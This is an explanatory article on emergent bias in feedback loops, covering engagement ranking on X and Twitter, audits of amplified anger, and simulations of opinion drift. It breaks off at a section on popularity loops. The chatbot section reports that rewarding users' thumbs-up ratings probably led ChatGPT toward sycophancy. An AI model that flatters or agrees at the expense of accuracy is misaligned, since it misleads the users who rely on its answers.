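# Emergent Bias in Feedback Loops Between People and Algorithms

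## What is emergent bias, and how does the loop between people and algorithms work?

Emergent bias is bias that arises when real people use a computer system, and that neither the people nor the system showed in that form beforehand. In social media feeds and chatbots, it usually comes from a feedback loop, in which people's behaviour trains an algorithm and the algorithm's output changes what they do next. Most research on it concerns either recommender systems, which predict how each user will respond to items and use those predictions to select and order them, or generative models, which write text or make images.

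Suppose a user of the social network X, formerly Twitter, sees a political post that infuriates her and writes an angry reply. The software logs the reply as engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, reposts and viewing time, and treats engagement as a sign of interest. Her "For You" feed then fills with similar posts. She replies to some of those too, which adds to the record of her apparent taste for them. This can happen without her asking for a feed of things that annoy her or any engineer intending to build one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied this mismatch between what people value and what they react to.

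### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced the term "emergent bias" in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others, and they sorted such biases by origin. Preexisting bias enters the system from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tool, or from forcing human matters into numbers and categories. Emergent bias appears only after the design is complete, once people use the system.

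One of their examples is an airline reservation system that ranks flights on a single carrier above journeys with a change of airline. Among airlines that all serve domestic routes, the rule favours nobody in particular. When international airlines join, the unchanged system no longer fits its users. It pushes the new airlines down the list because their passengers often need a second carrier to reach their destination.

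That mismatch is static because the rule stays the same while the world around it changes. A machine learning system that retrains on its users' behaviour has no fixed rule. It changes with its users, and they change with it, so a bias can build up round by round even if the designers understood their users perfectly at launch. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article posted online in 2026, credits the 1996 notion with capturing this risk almost perfectly, though Friedman and Nissenbaum may not have had it in mind. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) goes further, treating bias as an emergent property of the whole human-machine system rather than a defect of individual models. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a model trained on skewed records is defective before anyone uses it.

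### The loop, step by step

In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use the term "human-AI coevolution" for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They centre this process on a cycle in which users' choices supply the data that train a recommender, and the recommender then influences their later choices. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes the cycle as running from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour.

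The software picks a few items from an enormous stock and shows them to a person, who responds, sometimes after thought but often without much. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so the data over-represent them from the start.

Logging loses more information because it records the action but not the reason for it. In the notes that X (2026) published with the code of its feed, the list of actions that the model predicts has a single entry for replies, which covers both friendly and angry ones. The log also holds no evidence in favour of a post that was never shown, because, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, only recommended items receive feedback.

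In training, the developer adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the log better, and the adjusted model determines what users see next. Feedback can also occur without training. X's ranking model takes a user's recent engagement as an input, so an angry reply can change their next feed without changing the model. Retraining has a wider reach because it can change the model for everyone.

Outsiders see little of this feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended just before, and that nobody outside the platforms knows how often they retrain their recommenders. They also list what sets recommenders apart from older influences such as librarians, friends and television advertisements. Recommenders are present on every online platform, fit their suggestions to the individual, record both the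 suggestion and the choice, and can retrain with little or no human oversight.

### How a recommender system learns from people

The simplest recommenders rank items by popularity. Many others use collaborative filtering, which suggests to one user what people with similar histories chose. X's system works in two stages. It first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from elsewhere on the network. To find the latter, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, turns every post into another such list, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's best. A second model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

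score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X's notes don't include the values, but invented ones show how much they can affect the ranking. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an infuriating post and an 8% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the pleasant post scores slightly higher, at 0.11 to 0.10. If the weight of a reply rises to 5, the infuriating post scores higher, at 0.42 to 0.15, even though the user's behaviour hasn't changed.

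How X weighs replies is less certain. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a summary of the study by Epstein and colleagues, describes replies as an especially heavy signal. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Epstein said more cautiously that there is "some evidence" such algorithms learn more from replies.

### How a chatbot learns from people

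A language model first learns to predict how passages continue, using a large body of text written mostly by people. It can learn any patterns in that text, including prejudices. Later stages of training add people's reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal. It later concluded that this had probably contributed to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency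 to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Conversations with chatbots are also training material. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the May 2025 privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The loop therefore has the same steps as in a feed, except that the model gives an answer instead of a ranked list, and the user responds with a thumbs up or down or a follow-up message instead of a click. It is unclear from the policies how much any one chat affects the model.

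*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difference in audience is enough to make identical models diverge. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers. One copy received feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then tested both copies on 160 survey questions that were not used in training and on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family, and in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction. The researchers generated the feedback from survey data and made the contrast between audiences deliberately stark, so these percentages don't measure how far commercial chatbots have drifted. Some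 of the disagreement may also be random variation between training runs, though that would not explain why the political direction was the same in every run.

### Which part of the system the loop changes

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups them by the part of the system that a decision changes.

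| Part that changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion on a political issue |
| The features (recorded data about the person) | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| The sample (who remains in the system) | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| The model | A lender learns about repayment only from applicants who received a loan |
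| The outcome (the event the model predicts) | A forecast of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

Several of these can run at the same time. The angry reply on X changes the user's recorded history and may enter the data for the next version of the model. If months of such posts make her more hostile, the loop has changed her as well.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In the run where the loop acts on the sample, group 1 is on average more interested in the item than group 2. Users who do not receive the recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the users already there. The groups start almost equal, at 496 and 504 users, but after 10,000 steps group 2 has only 89. The loop therefore created the under-representation of group 2 rather than enlarging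 an existing one. When recommendations act on the person instead, they raise interest in users who receive them and lower it in users who do not, and the two groups drift towards opposite extremes.

The loop through the features has the opposite effect. In this case, both groups are equally interested in the item, but the system starts out underestimating group 2's interest. Each new observation of what these users click on corrects the system's data about them, and the error shrinks to about zero. The loop through the model also leads to accurate predictions, but this takes much longer for group 2 than for group 1 because the system mostly gathers data on people to whom it already recommends the item.

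The repair depends on the simulation's assumption that new observations are accurate evidence of interest. A loop through the features corrects its own errors when people click on what they like, but reinforces them when people reply to what they loathe. Engineers call a loop "positive" when it reinforces a change and "negative" when it dampens one, regardless of whether the result is good. Whether a bias grows or levels off depends on the loop gain, which is how much of the bias returns after each full cycle.

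### Biased input, biased algorithm, biased interaction

People discussing "algorithmic bias" often conflate faults that have different causes and remedies. The example of predictive policing, in which software uses past crime reports to assign police patrols, lets us distinguish them.

If the police have for years patrolled one district more heavily than another with the same amount of crime, their reports will overstate crime in the first district. The reports are then a biased input, and even a sensible program will reproduce that bias. The algorithm itself is biased if the reports are sound but the program handles them badly, for instance by wrongly assigning reports from boundary streets, always to the same district. An auditor can find this second kind of bias by running the program on data with known properties.

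Finally, suppose that the reports are sound, the program has no such flaw, and the two districts have equal crime. By chance, one district has one more report than the other on the first day, so the program sends the officers there. They record the crimes they find and none in the other district, so the next day's prediction favours the same place, with more records to support it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and co-authors with this structure, in which the program kept sending police back to the same districts until the distribution of recorded crime no longer resembled the historical data. Ensign and co-authors proposed changing how newly discovered crimes enter the system, without altering the old records, to keep the program from counting the effect of its own patrols as new information about crime.

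A test on a fixed set of data will miss this last kind of bias, because the data do not change in response to the program's decisions. Cleaning the data once will not eliminate the bias, since the next few weeks of patrols bring it back. In practice, the causes combine. Biased input means the loop starts out skewed, and a crude rule, such as sending everyone to the top-ranked district, makes the bias grow faster.

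### Bias relative to what?

Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias requires unfairness. Much of the work on feedback loops uses the word more broadly, for any systematic deviation of judgements, exposure or output from a baseline, and treats fairness as a separate question. In this broader sense, "bias" is meaningful only when the baseline is specified.

Whether a ranked feed amplifies anger depends on what it is compared with. A user's ranked feed might contain 60 angry posts in every 100, compared with 50 in her chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows with the newest first. The average across the platform might be 20, and her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants rather than what her engagement suggests, might be 10. Her ranked feed is then 10 points above the chronological feed, 40 above the platform average and 50 above her stated preference.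 If she followed angrier accounts and the chronological figure were 70, the same ranked feed would reduce her exposure to anger relative to the chronological feed but still exceed the other two figures. Careful studies therefore state the comparison along with the finding. For example, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports amplification "relative to a reverse-chronological baseline". A chronological feed is not neutral, however, because it favours accounts that post often and may include accounts the user followed because of an earlier recommendation.

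In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, how biased the outcome appears depends on the baseline. Group 2's final share of 8.9% is severe under-representation compared with the even split at the start. But group 2 was less interested in the item to begin with. If interest follows a bell curve with the averages and spread that the researchers chose, then in an evenly divided population only about 9% of the people interested enough to receive the item would come from group 2. Compared with that baseline, the platform ends up with almost no bias.

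## Which human tendencies does engagement ranking amplify?

Engagement ranking favours posts that people reliably react to, whatever their reasons, so it amplifies the tendencies that make people react. Researchers point mainly to people's attention to certain kinds of social information, their impulsive choices, and their urge to answer someone they disagree with.

### Attention, impulse and the urge to answer

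People attend closely to information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional, which William Brady and colleagues named PRIME in 2023. Prestigious information comes from people who are successful or admired, and in-group information comes from one's own side or concerns it. On this account, the habit developed because in a small community it usually helps to copy successful people, keep up with one's own group and notice quickly when somebody has broken a rule or is frightened. An algorithm that ranks by attention shows people much more of this information, whether or not they can learn anything from it. As Milli and colleagues summarise the theory, people then misperceive one another and come into conflict more.

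PRIME explains what catches people's attention, but content that catches their attention isn't necessarily harmful to them. A football fan whose feed is full of her team's star players sees prestigious, in-group and emotional information, and she may be delighted with it. To show that the feed works against her wishes, researchers would have to show that she reacts to things she would rather not see.

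Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of such inconsistent preferences. Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which acts in the moment, and a considered side, which cares whether the time was well spent. The researchers showed that a platform trying to make its users happy can still fail if it observes only their engagement.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first video a woman watches in an evening is worth 3 units to her on reflection, later ones are worth nothing, and the time each video takes would be worth 1 unit if spent on something else. She would do best to stop after one. But after each video she watches another on impulse with probability p, so she watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average. If p is 0.5, she watches two on average and gains 1 unit. If the platform finds more tempting videos and p rises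 to 0.9, she watches ten on average and loses 7 units. If the videos improve instead, so that all ten are worth 3 units each, she again watches ten but gains 20 units. The platform's log shows ten videos in both cases. A feed can also lose users by being too engaging, because she may delete the app if she foresees the bad evening.

An angry reply need not be a lapse of self-control. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz (2024) call people's tendency to engage more with posts that contradict their ideology the "confrontation effect." Someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be glad the next day that she did, but the software mistakenly treats her reply as a sign that she wants to see more such claims.

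### How the ranking formula rewards provocation

The ranking formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Twitter published a set of weights in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the released code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, or 27 times as much. Another early analysis, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 retweets and a like with half a retweet, which would make a reply worth 54 likes. The two may have used different versions of the weights file, since Twitter had already revised it once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

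If a ranking system gives likes a weight of 0.5 and replies a weight of 13.5, a pleasant post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175. A provoking post with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28. The provoking post scores more than twice as high, even though its chances of a like and a reply add up to only 4%, compared with 10.5% for the pleasant post. It would match the pleasant post's score with only about a 0.8% chance of a reply.

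JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's more recent code, explains that weights multiply predicted probabilities rather than counts of past actions, and that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. A weight of 13.5 therefore doesn't mean that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. The post that provokes replies still ranks highest, whatever the company intended. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the 2023 version also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as marking a tweet as uninteresting, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time giving it.

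Platforms change their weights often. An earlier release of X's code in 2026 left them out, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted, but in August 2026 the company published a much larger one that includes them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In JOPR's reading, a like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply is down to 5. An original post from someone whom the user follows and who follows the user back gets a reply weight of 20. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have their final score multiplied by 0.75. Applied to the same two posts, and leaving out every other action and adjustment, these rules give the following scores:

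| Author of the post | Pleasant post | Provoking post |
|---|---|---|
| Account the user follows, 2023 weights | 0.1175 | 0.28 |
| Account the user follows, August 2026 weights | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Mutual follow, August 2026 weights | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Stranger, August 2026 weights | 0.056 | 0.083 |

X raised the weight for mutual follows in response to this problem. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into angry replies. X had therefore given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code that JOPR describes adds 15 to a weight of 5, which multiplies it by four rather than fifteen, and Bier gave no data for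 the reduction. The change plausibly helps, because a friend's pleasant post (0.15) now outscores a stranger's provocation (0.083). But it doesn't distinguish friendly replies from angry ones, so a friend's provocation scores higher still, at 0.41.

### What Twitter's feed amplified in 2023

To find out what the formula did in practice, rather than in a worked example, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its weights. They recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the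 tweet's leaning, judged whether its author expressed hostility towards a political out-group, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 SD each. Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the out-group, both by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. The difference in anger was largest for political tweets, whose authors expressed 0.75 SD more anger and whose readers felt 0.37 SD more.

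The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back. Readers felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The feed seems to have favoured strong emotion in general as well as anger in particular, which fits the emotional part of the PRIME account. The audit did not test the part about prestige. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, found that the engagement feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts than the chronological feed did. However, it attributed much of this to Elon Musk, and the prominence of the platform's owner is weak evidence of a general taste for prestige.

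The audit compares two feeds for the same person, so the choice of whom to follow cannot by itself explain the differences. Earlier studies had mostly found that emotional tweets get more engagement, which could mean that people follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels gave similar results to the readers' labels. But their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past them. The algorithm probably influences the chronological feed too, because people first found some of the accounts they follow in the ranked feed and some authors have learned to write what ranks well. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it does not show whether these add up to a lasting change in political opinion.

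### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues asked whether X's feed favours its users' values, and looked for an explanation in the users' own behaviour. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample nationally representative. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, including caring, tradition, hedonism and dominance. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

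The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They compared the result with each participant's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. For the values that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15. So people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but the ranking tended to pick out the posts that suited them less. This tendency is weak on average, and the finding doesn't cover posts that X adds from accounts people don't follow.

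It was also much stronger for Democrats:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

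Both groups thought the algorithm suited them better than it did. The posts they liked and reposted matched their values well. The posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's news report on the study, overstates this in describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This isn't true of likes or reposts, which made up over nine tenths of the recorded engagement.

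Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but they can matter a great deal if they are weighted heavily. If every other action counted as a like and a reply counted 27 times as much, replies would supply about two thirds of the weighted total. With the August 2026 weights, they would supply about 42%. These figures are rough, because the formula uses predictions and the weights in force in autumn 2024 may have differed from both sets. Still, they show how the least representative part of a user's behaviour could strongly influence their feed. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts, and they reply again.

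The researchers did not test this loop directly, and the evidence for its crucial step is thin. The individual engagement data came from only 149 participants, who took 961 actions. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were about 65 replies, split between the parties. The study is also observational, and the researchers call for a larger-scale experiment.

The gap between the two parties may have causes other than a difference in how they reply. Across the sample, the algorithm favoured posts expressing conservation values, such as tradition, security and following rules, and demoted those expressing care for other people and for nature. Applied to everyone, that tilt would suit people who value tradition and security even if nobody wrote angry replies. The total likes, reposts and replies that posts received across the platform also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so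 the general popularity of right-leaning material may play a part. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that right-leaning accounts already gained exposure from Twitter's engagement feed before the platform became X, whereas left-leaning accounts did better in the chronological feed. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause might be the supply of right-wing content or something psychological about how partisans react, but declined to speculate further.

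X could test these explanations by lowering the reply weight for a random half of its users. If the gap between the parties shrank in that half, replies would be at least partly responsible. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would more likely be what people post or what is popular across the platform. X's change to the reply predictor might have provided such a test, but Bier reported only the overall fall in ragebait.

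### Does engagement reveal a preference or a weakness?

Platforms that rank by engagement rely on revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. If that were right, users should prefer the tweets in a ranked feed to those in a chronological one. Milli and colleagues found that users preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and rated the algorithm's selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological selection. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent does not match stated preference, at least for political tweets.

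An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found a similar split between what people actually wanted to consume and what they ideally wanted to. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The tempting choice reflected a real preference that conflicted with another one, and wasn't purely a mistake, because enjoyment has some value.

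An alternative to ranking by engagement is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on the tweets they had collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

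The new feed's drawback was that it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When asked to reflect, people objected less to abuse of their opponents than to abuse of their own side. Readers' feelings about the two parties afterwards did not differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's.

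Agan and co-authors found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed users more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. This supports the idea that engagement ranking exploits impulses people would overcome if they stopped to think. But Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups on Twitter, and suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly deliberate. Their pool of twenty tweets limits what one can conclude, since Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preference also may not have to favour the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile, the feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

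There is also a good case for using engagement as a signal. Engagement data is plentiful, whereas few users answer surveys or press a "show less" button, so stated preferences are much harder to predict. People may also tell a researcher that they want balanced reporting because it sounds better, even if they never read it. Some apparent manipulation is actually demand. Milli and colleagues recount that many viewers of extreme YouTube channels got there through subscriptions or links from other sites, rather than through recommendations. In Epstein and colleagues' data, likes and reposts fitted people's stated values quite well, which suggests that engagement reflects more than weakness.

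These are strong arguments for using engagement, but they don't justify treating all of it alike. Users usually approve of what they repost, but a reply may express support or hostility, and long viewing time may reflect interest or an inability to stop. Inferring preferences is therefore reasonable from reposts but doubtful from replies and viewing time, especially when the subject is politics. A platform could keep using engagement data but give less weight to ambiguous actions, or predict whether a reply will be friendly.

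Some platforms already use both engagement and survey answers to rank posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions about individual posts and include those predictions in the ranking, and that doing so can improve user retention. Researchers have gone further and let people rank a feed by values they choose, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). Engagement still dominates on the large platforms, however, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because companies that depend on advertising have reason to fear any change that might reduce the time people spend there.

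## When does a feedback loop amplify a bias, and when does it fade?

The bias in a feedback loop keeps growing only if each full cycle returns at least as much bias as went in. If each cycle returns less, the bias levels off, and it fades once people stop adding to it.

### Loop gain in a simple example

The simplest model of this fits on one line:

next bias = h + g × current bias

Here h is the bias that people bring to each round on their own, and g is the loop gain. The gain is the factor by which the algorithm multiplies the bias in people's behaviour, times the share of the enlarged bias that people then adopt. Suppose h is 3 points, the algorithm multiplies bias by five, and people adopt 15% of the result. The gain is then 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. If people adopt 25% instead, it is 1.25.

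| Round | Bias with a gain of 0.75 | Bias with a gain of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 99.8 |
| Eventually | 12 | Whatever the ceiling is |

With a gain of 0.75, the bias approaches h/(1 − g) = 12. At that level, the loop returns 9 points each round and people add the other 3. A loop can therefore quadruple the bias people bring to it even when its gain is below 1. A bias that starts at 20 falls to the same 12, and if people stopped adding new bias, it would shrink by a quarter each round. With a gain of 1.25, the bias keeps growing until it reaches a limit, such as a feed that already consists entirely of one kind of post.

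When the gain is close to 1, a small change in the gain greatly changes the final bias. The bias settles at 30 if the gain is 0.9 and at 60 if it is 0.95. In the example, misjudging people's uptake by ten percentage points could lead someone to confuse a bias of 12 with one that grows to the ceiling.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues applied an equation of the same form to a user's interest in an item that a recommender keeps showing, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They call the interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the linear version, this happens if the gain is above 1 or below −1. When the gain is below −1, the user alternates between wanting the item and avoiding it, more strongly each time.

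Jiang and colleagues also studied a more realistic version that includes chance. The user's interest rises a little when she clicks on an item and falls a little when she ignores it. Greater interest makes the next click more likely, so her interest drifts towards one extreme or the other. They proved that this happens under mild conditions as long as the system never stops showing the item. Even random recommendations have this effect, though slowly. In their view, how the user's interest responds to what she sees determines whether it degenerates, and the recommender mostly determines how fast.

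In the main simulation, a recommender chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Every system except the random one soon recommended only the five items in which the user's interest had grown most. A system with perfect knowledge of her interests did so faster than two that learned by trial and error, so in this case better predictions sped up the loop. Adding a little random noise to the perfect system made it faster still, because it came across items in which her interest grew even more easily.

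All this rests on the assumption that clicking on something makes people want more of it. If each click instead lowered their interest, as when someone tires of a song, the same kind of rule would pull their interest back towards the middle.

### How two similar users drift apart

Opinions can follow the same pattern as interests. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, review research that treats recommenders the way engineers treat thermostats and autopilots, and illustrate it with a small model. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, which changes every round:

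new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × stance of the recommended item

The number α measures how strongly an item influences the user. The recommender shows items with a stance of 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5, and items with a stance of 0 to everyone else.

With α = 0.1, users move a tenth of the way towards what they see in each round. Two users who start with opinions of 0.51 and 0.49 are at 0.56 and 0.44 after one round, 0.83 and 0.17 after ten, and 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty. They diverge because the recommender shows them opposite things based on a difference of 0.02, even though neither had any leaning towards extremes. The gain in this model is very large at the midpoint, where a tiny difference decides which feed a user gets, and below 1 everywhere else, because two users with the same feed become more alike. The population therefore splits into two camps, and each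 camp grows more uniform.

The split also depends on the recommender showing each user only the most extreme items on her side. If it showed her items that matched her opinion exactly, her opinion would not change under the formula.

De Pasquale and colleagues then add a diversity parameter, ε, which is the probability that the recommender picks a random stance between 0 and 1 instead of the matching extreme. A user in the upper camp then sees items with an average stance of 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.2, the two camps hover around 0.9 and 0.1 instead of reaching 1 and 0, and a user near the middle may cross over by chance. In simulations with 100 users, more diversity reduced both polarization and engagement, though the drop in engagement follows from the assumption that people engage more with what they agree with.

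The starting opinion has no lasting hold on anyone in this model. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, gave it one. Their single user reads a news site on which every article is either for (+1) or against (−1) some policy, and her opinion lies between those values:

new opinion = a × prejudice + b × current opinion + c × position of the article

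Her prejudice is her initial opinion, and the three weights add up to 1. She clicks on an article with probability (1 + opinion × position)/2, so at an opinion of 0.3 she clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against. The recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time and the other position 5% of the time.

Once the recommender has settled on a position, her opinion averages

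(a × prejudice ± 0.9 × c) / (a + c)

in the long run, with a plus if it settled on articles in favour and a minus if it settled on articles against. One of the paper's examples has a = 0.15, b = 0.7, c = 0.15 and a prejudice of 0.3. She ends up at 0.6 or at −0.3, and simulations produced both kinds of history. A few chance clicks early on can decide which. If she lands at −0.3, she really does click more on articles against the policy, so the click record confirms the recommender's choice. An evenly mixed feed would have left her at 0.15. The bias towards −0.3 is emergent in the strict sense, since she began on the other side and the software had no preference.

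The recommender also gets more clicks when her opinion is more extreme. At 0.6, she clicks on about 77% of what it shows her, compared with 50% in an evenly mixed feed. Maximising clicks makes her more extreme, even if the recommender isn't designed to do so.

How far she moves depends mainly on how persuadable she is. If the weight of her prejudice rises to 0.27 and the weight of the articles falls to 0.03, the recommender can no longer settle on articles against the policy, and she ends up at 0.36, barely above where she began. Outside sources also matter. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that only recommendations move their user, who has no friends and reads nothing else. If half of her news came from balanced sources elsewhere, the two outcomes would be about 0.38 and −0.08 instead of 0.6 and −0.3.

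A population's initial opinions can even reverse the direction of a feedback loop's effect. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users of a video app who could like, dislike or skip videos with 21 different stances. When most users started near neutral, a highly selective recommender raised the spread of opinions by about 34% and a measure of extremism by about 69%. When users started in two opposed camps, the same recommender reduced both measures. This resembles the linear example, in which a bias of 0 rises to 12 and a bias of 20 falls to 12. A before-and-after comparison on a real platform could also show polarization rising or falling, depending on how polarized its users were at the start.

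At one intermediate setting, a single mild video sometimes went viral and drew almost everyone towards it. Davidson and Ye made their simulated users easy to influence by giving their initial opinions only a tenth of the weight. When they repeated the simulations with much more stubborn users, the pattern was similar but the effects were much smaller.

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a recommender that balances engagement against penalties for polarization and for moving opinions away from a baseline. If engagement has too much weight relative to the penalties, the recommender's objective no longer guarantees that opinions settle. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) adds that beyond this limit, there may not be a best recommendation. Opinions may still settle without the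 guarantee, however, and the first model assumes that the recommender can observe every user's opinion, which no platform can do.

### Popularity loops

A loop can also work through the ranking without changing anyone's opinions. Early clicks move an item up the list, where it gets more clicks, so an item that gets ahead early by chance can stay ahead.

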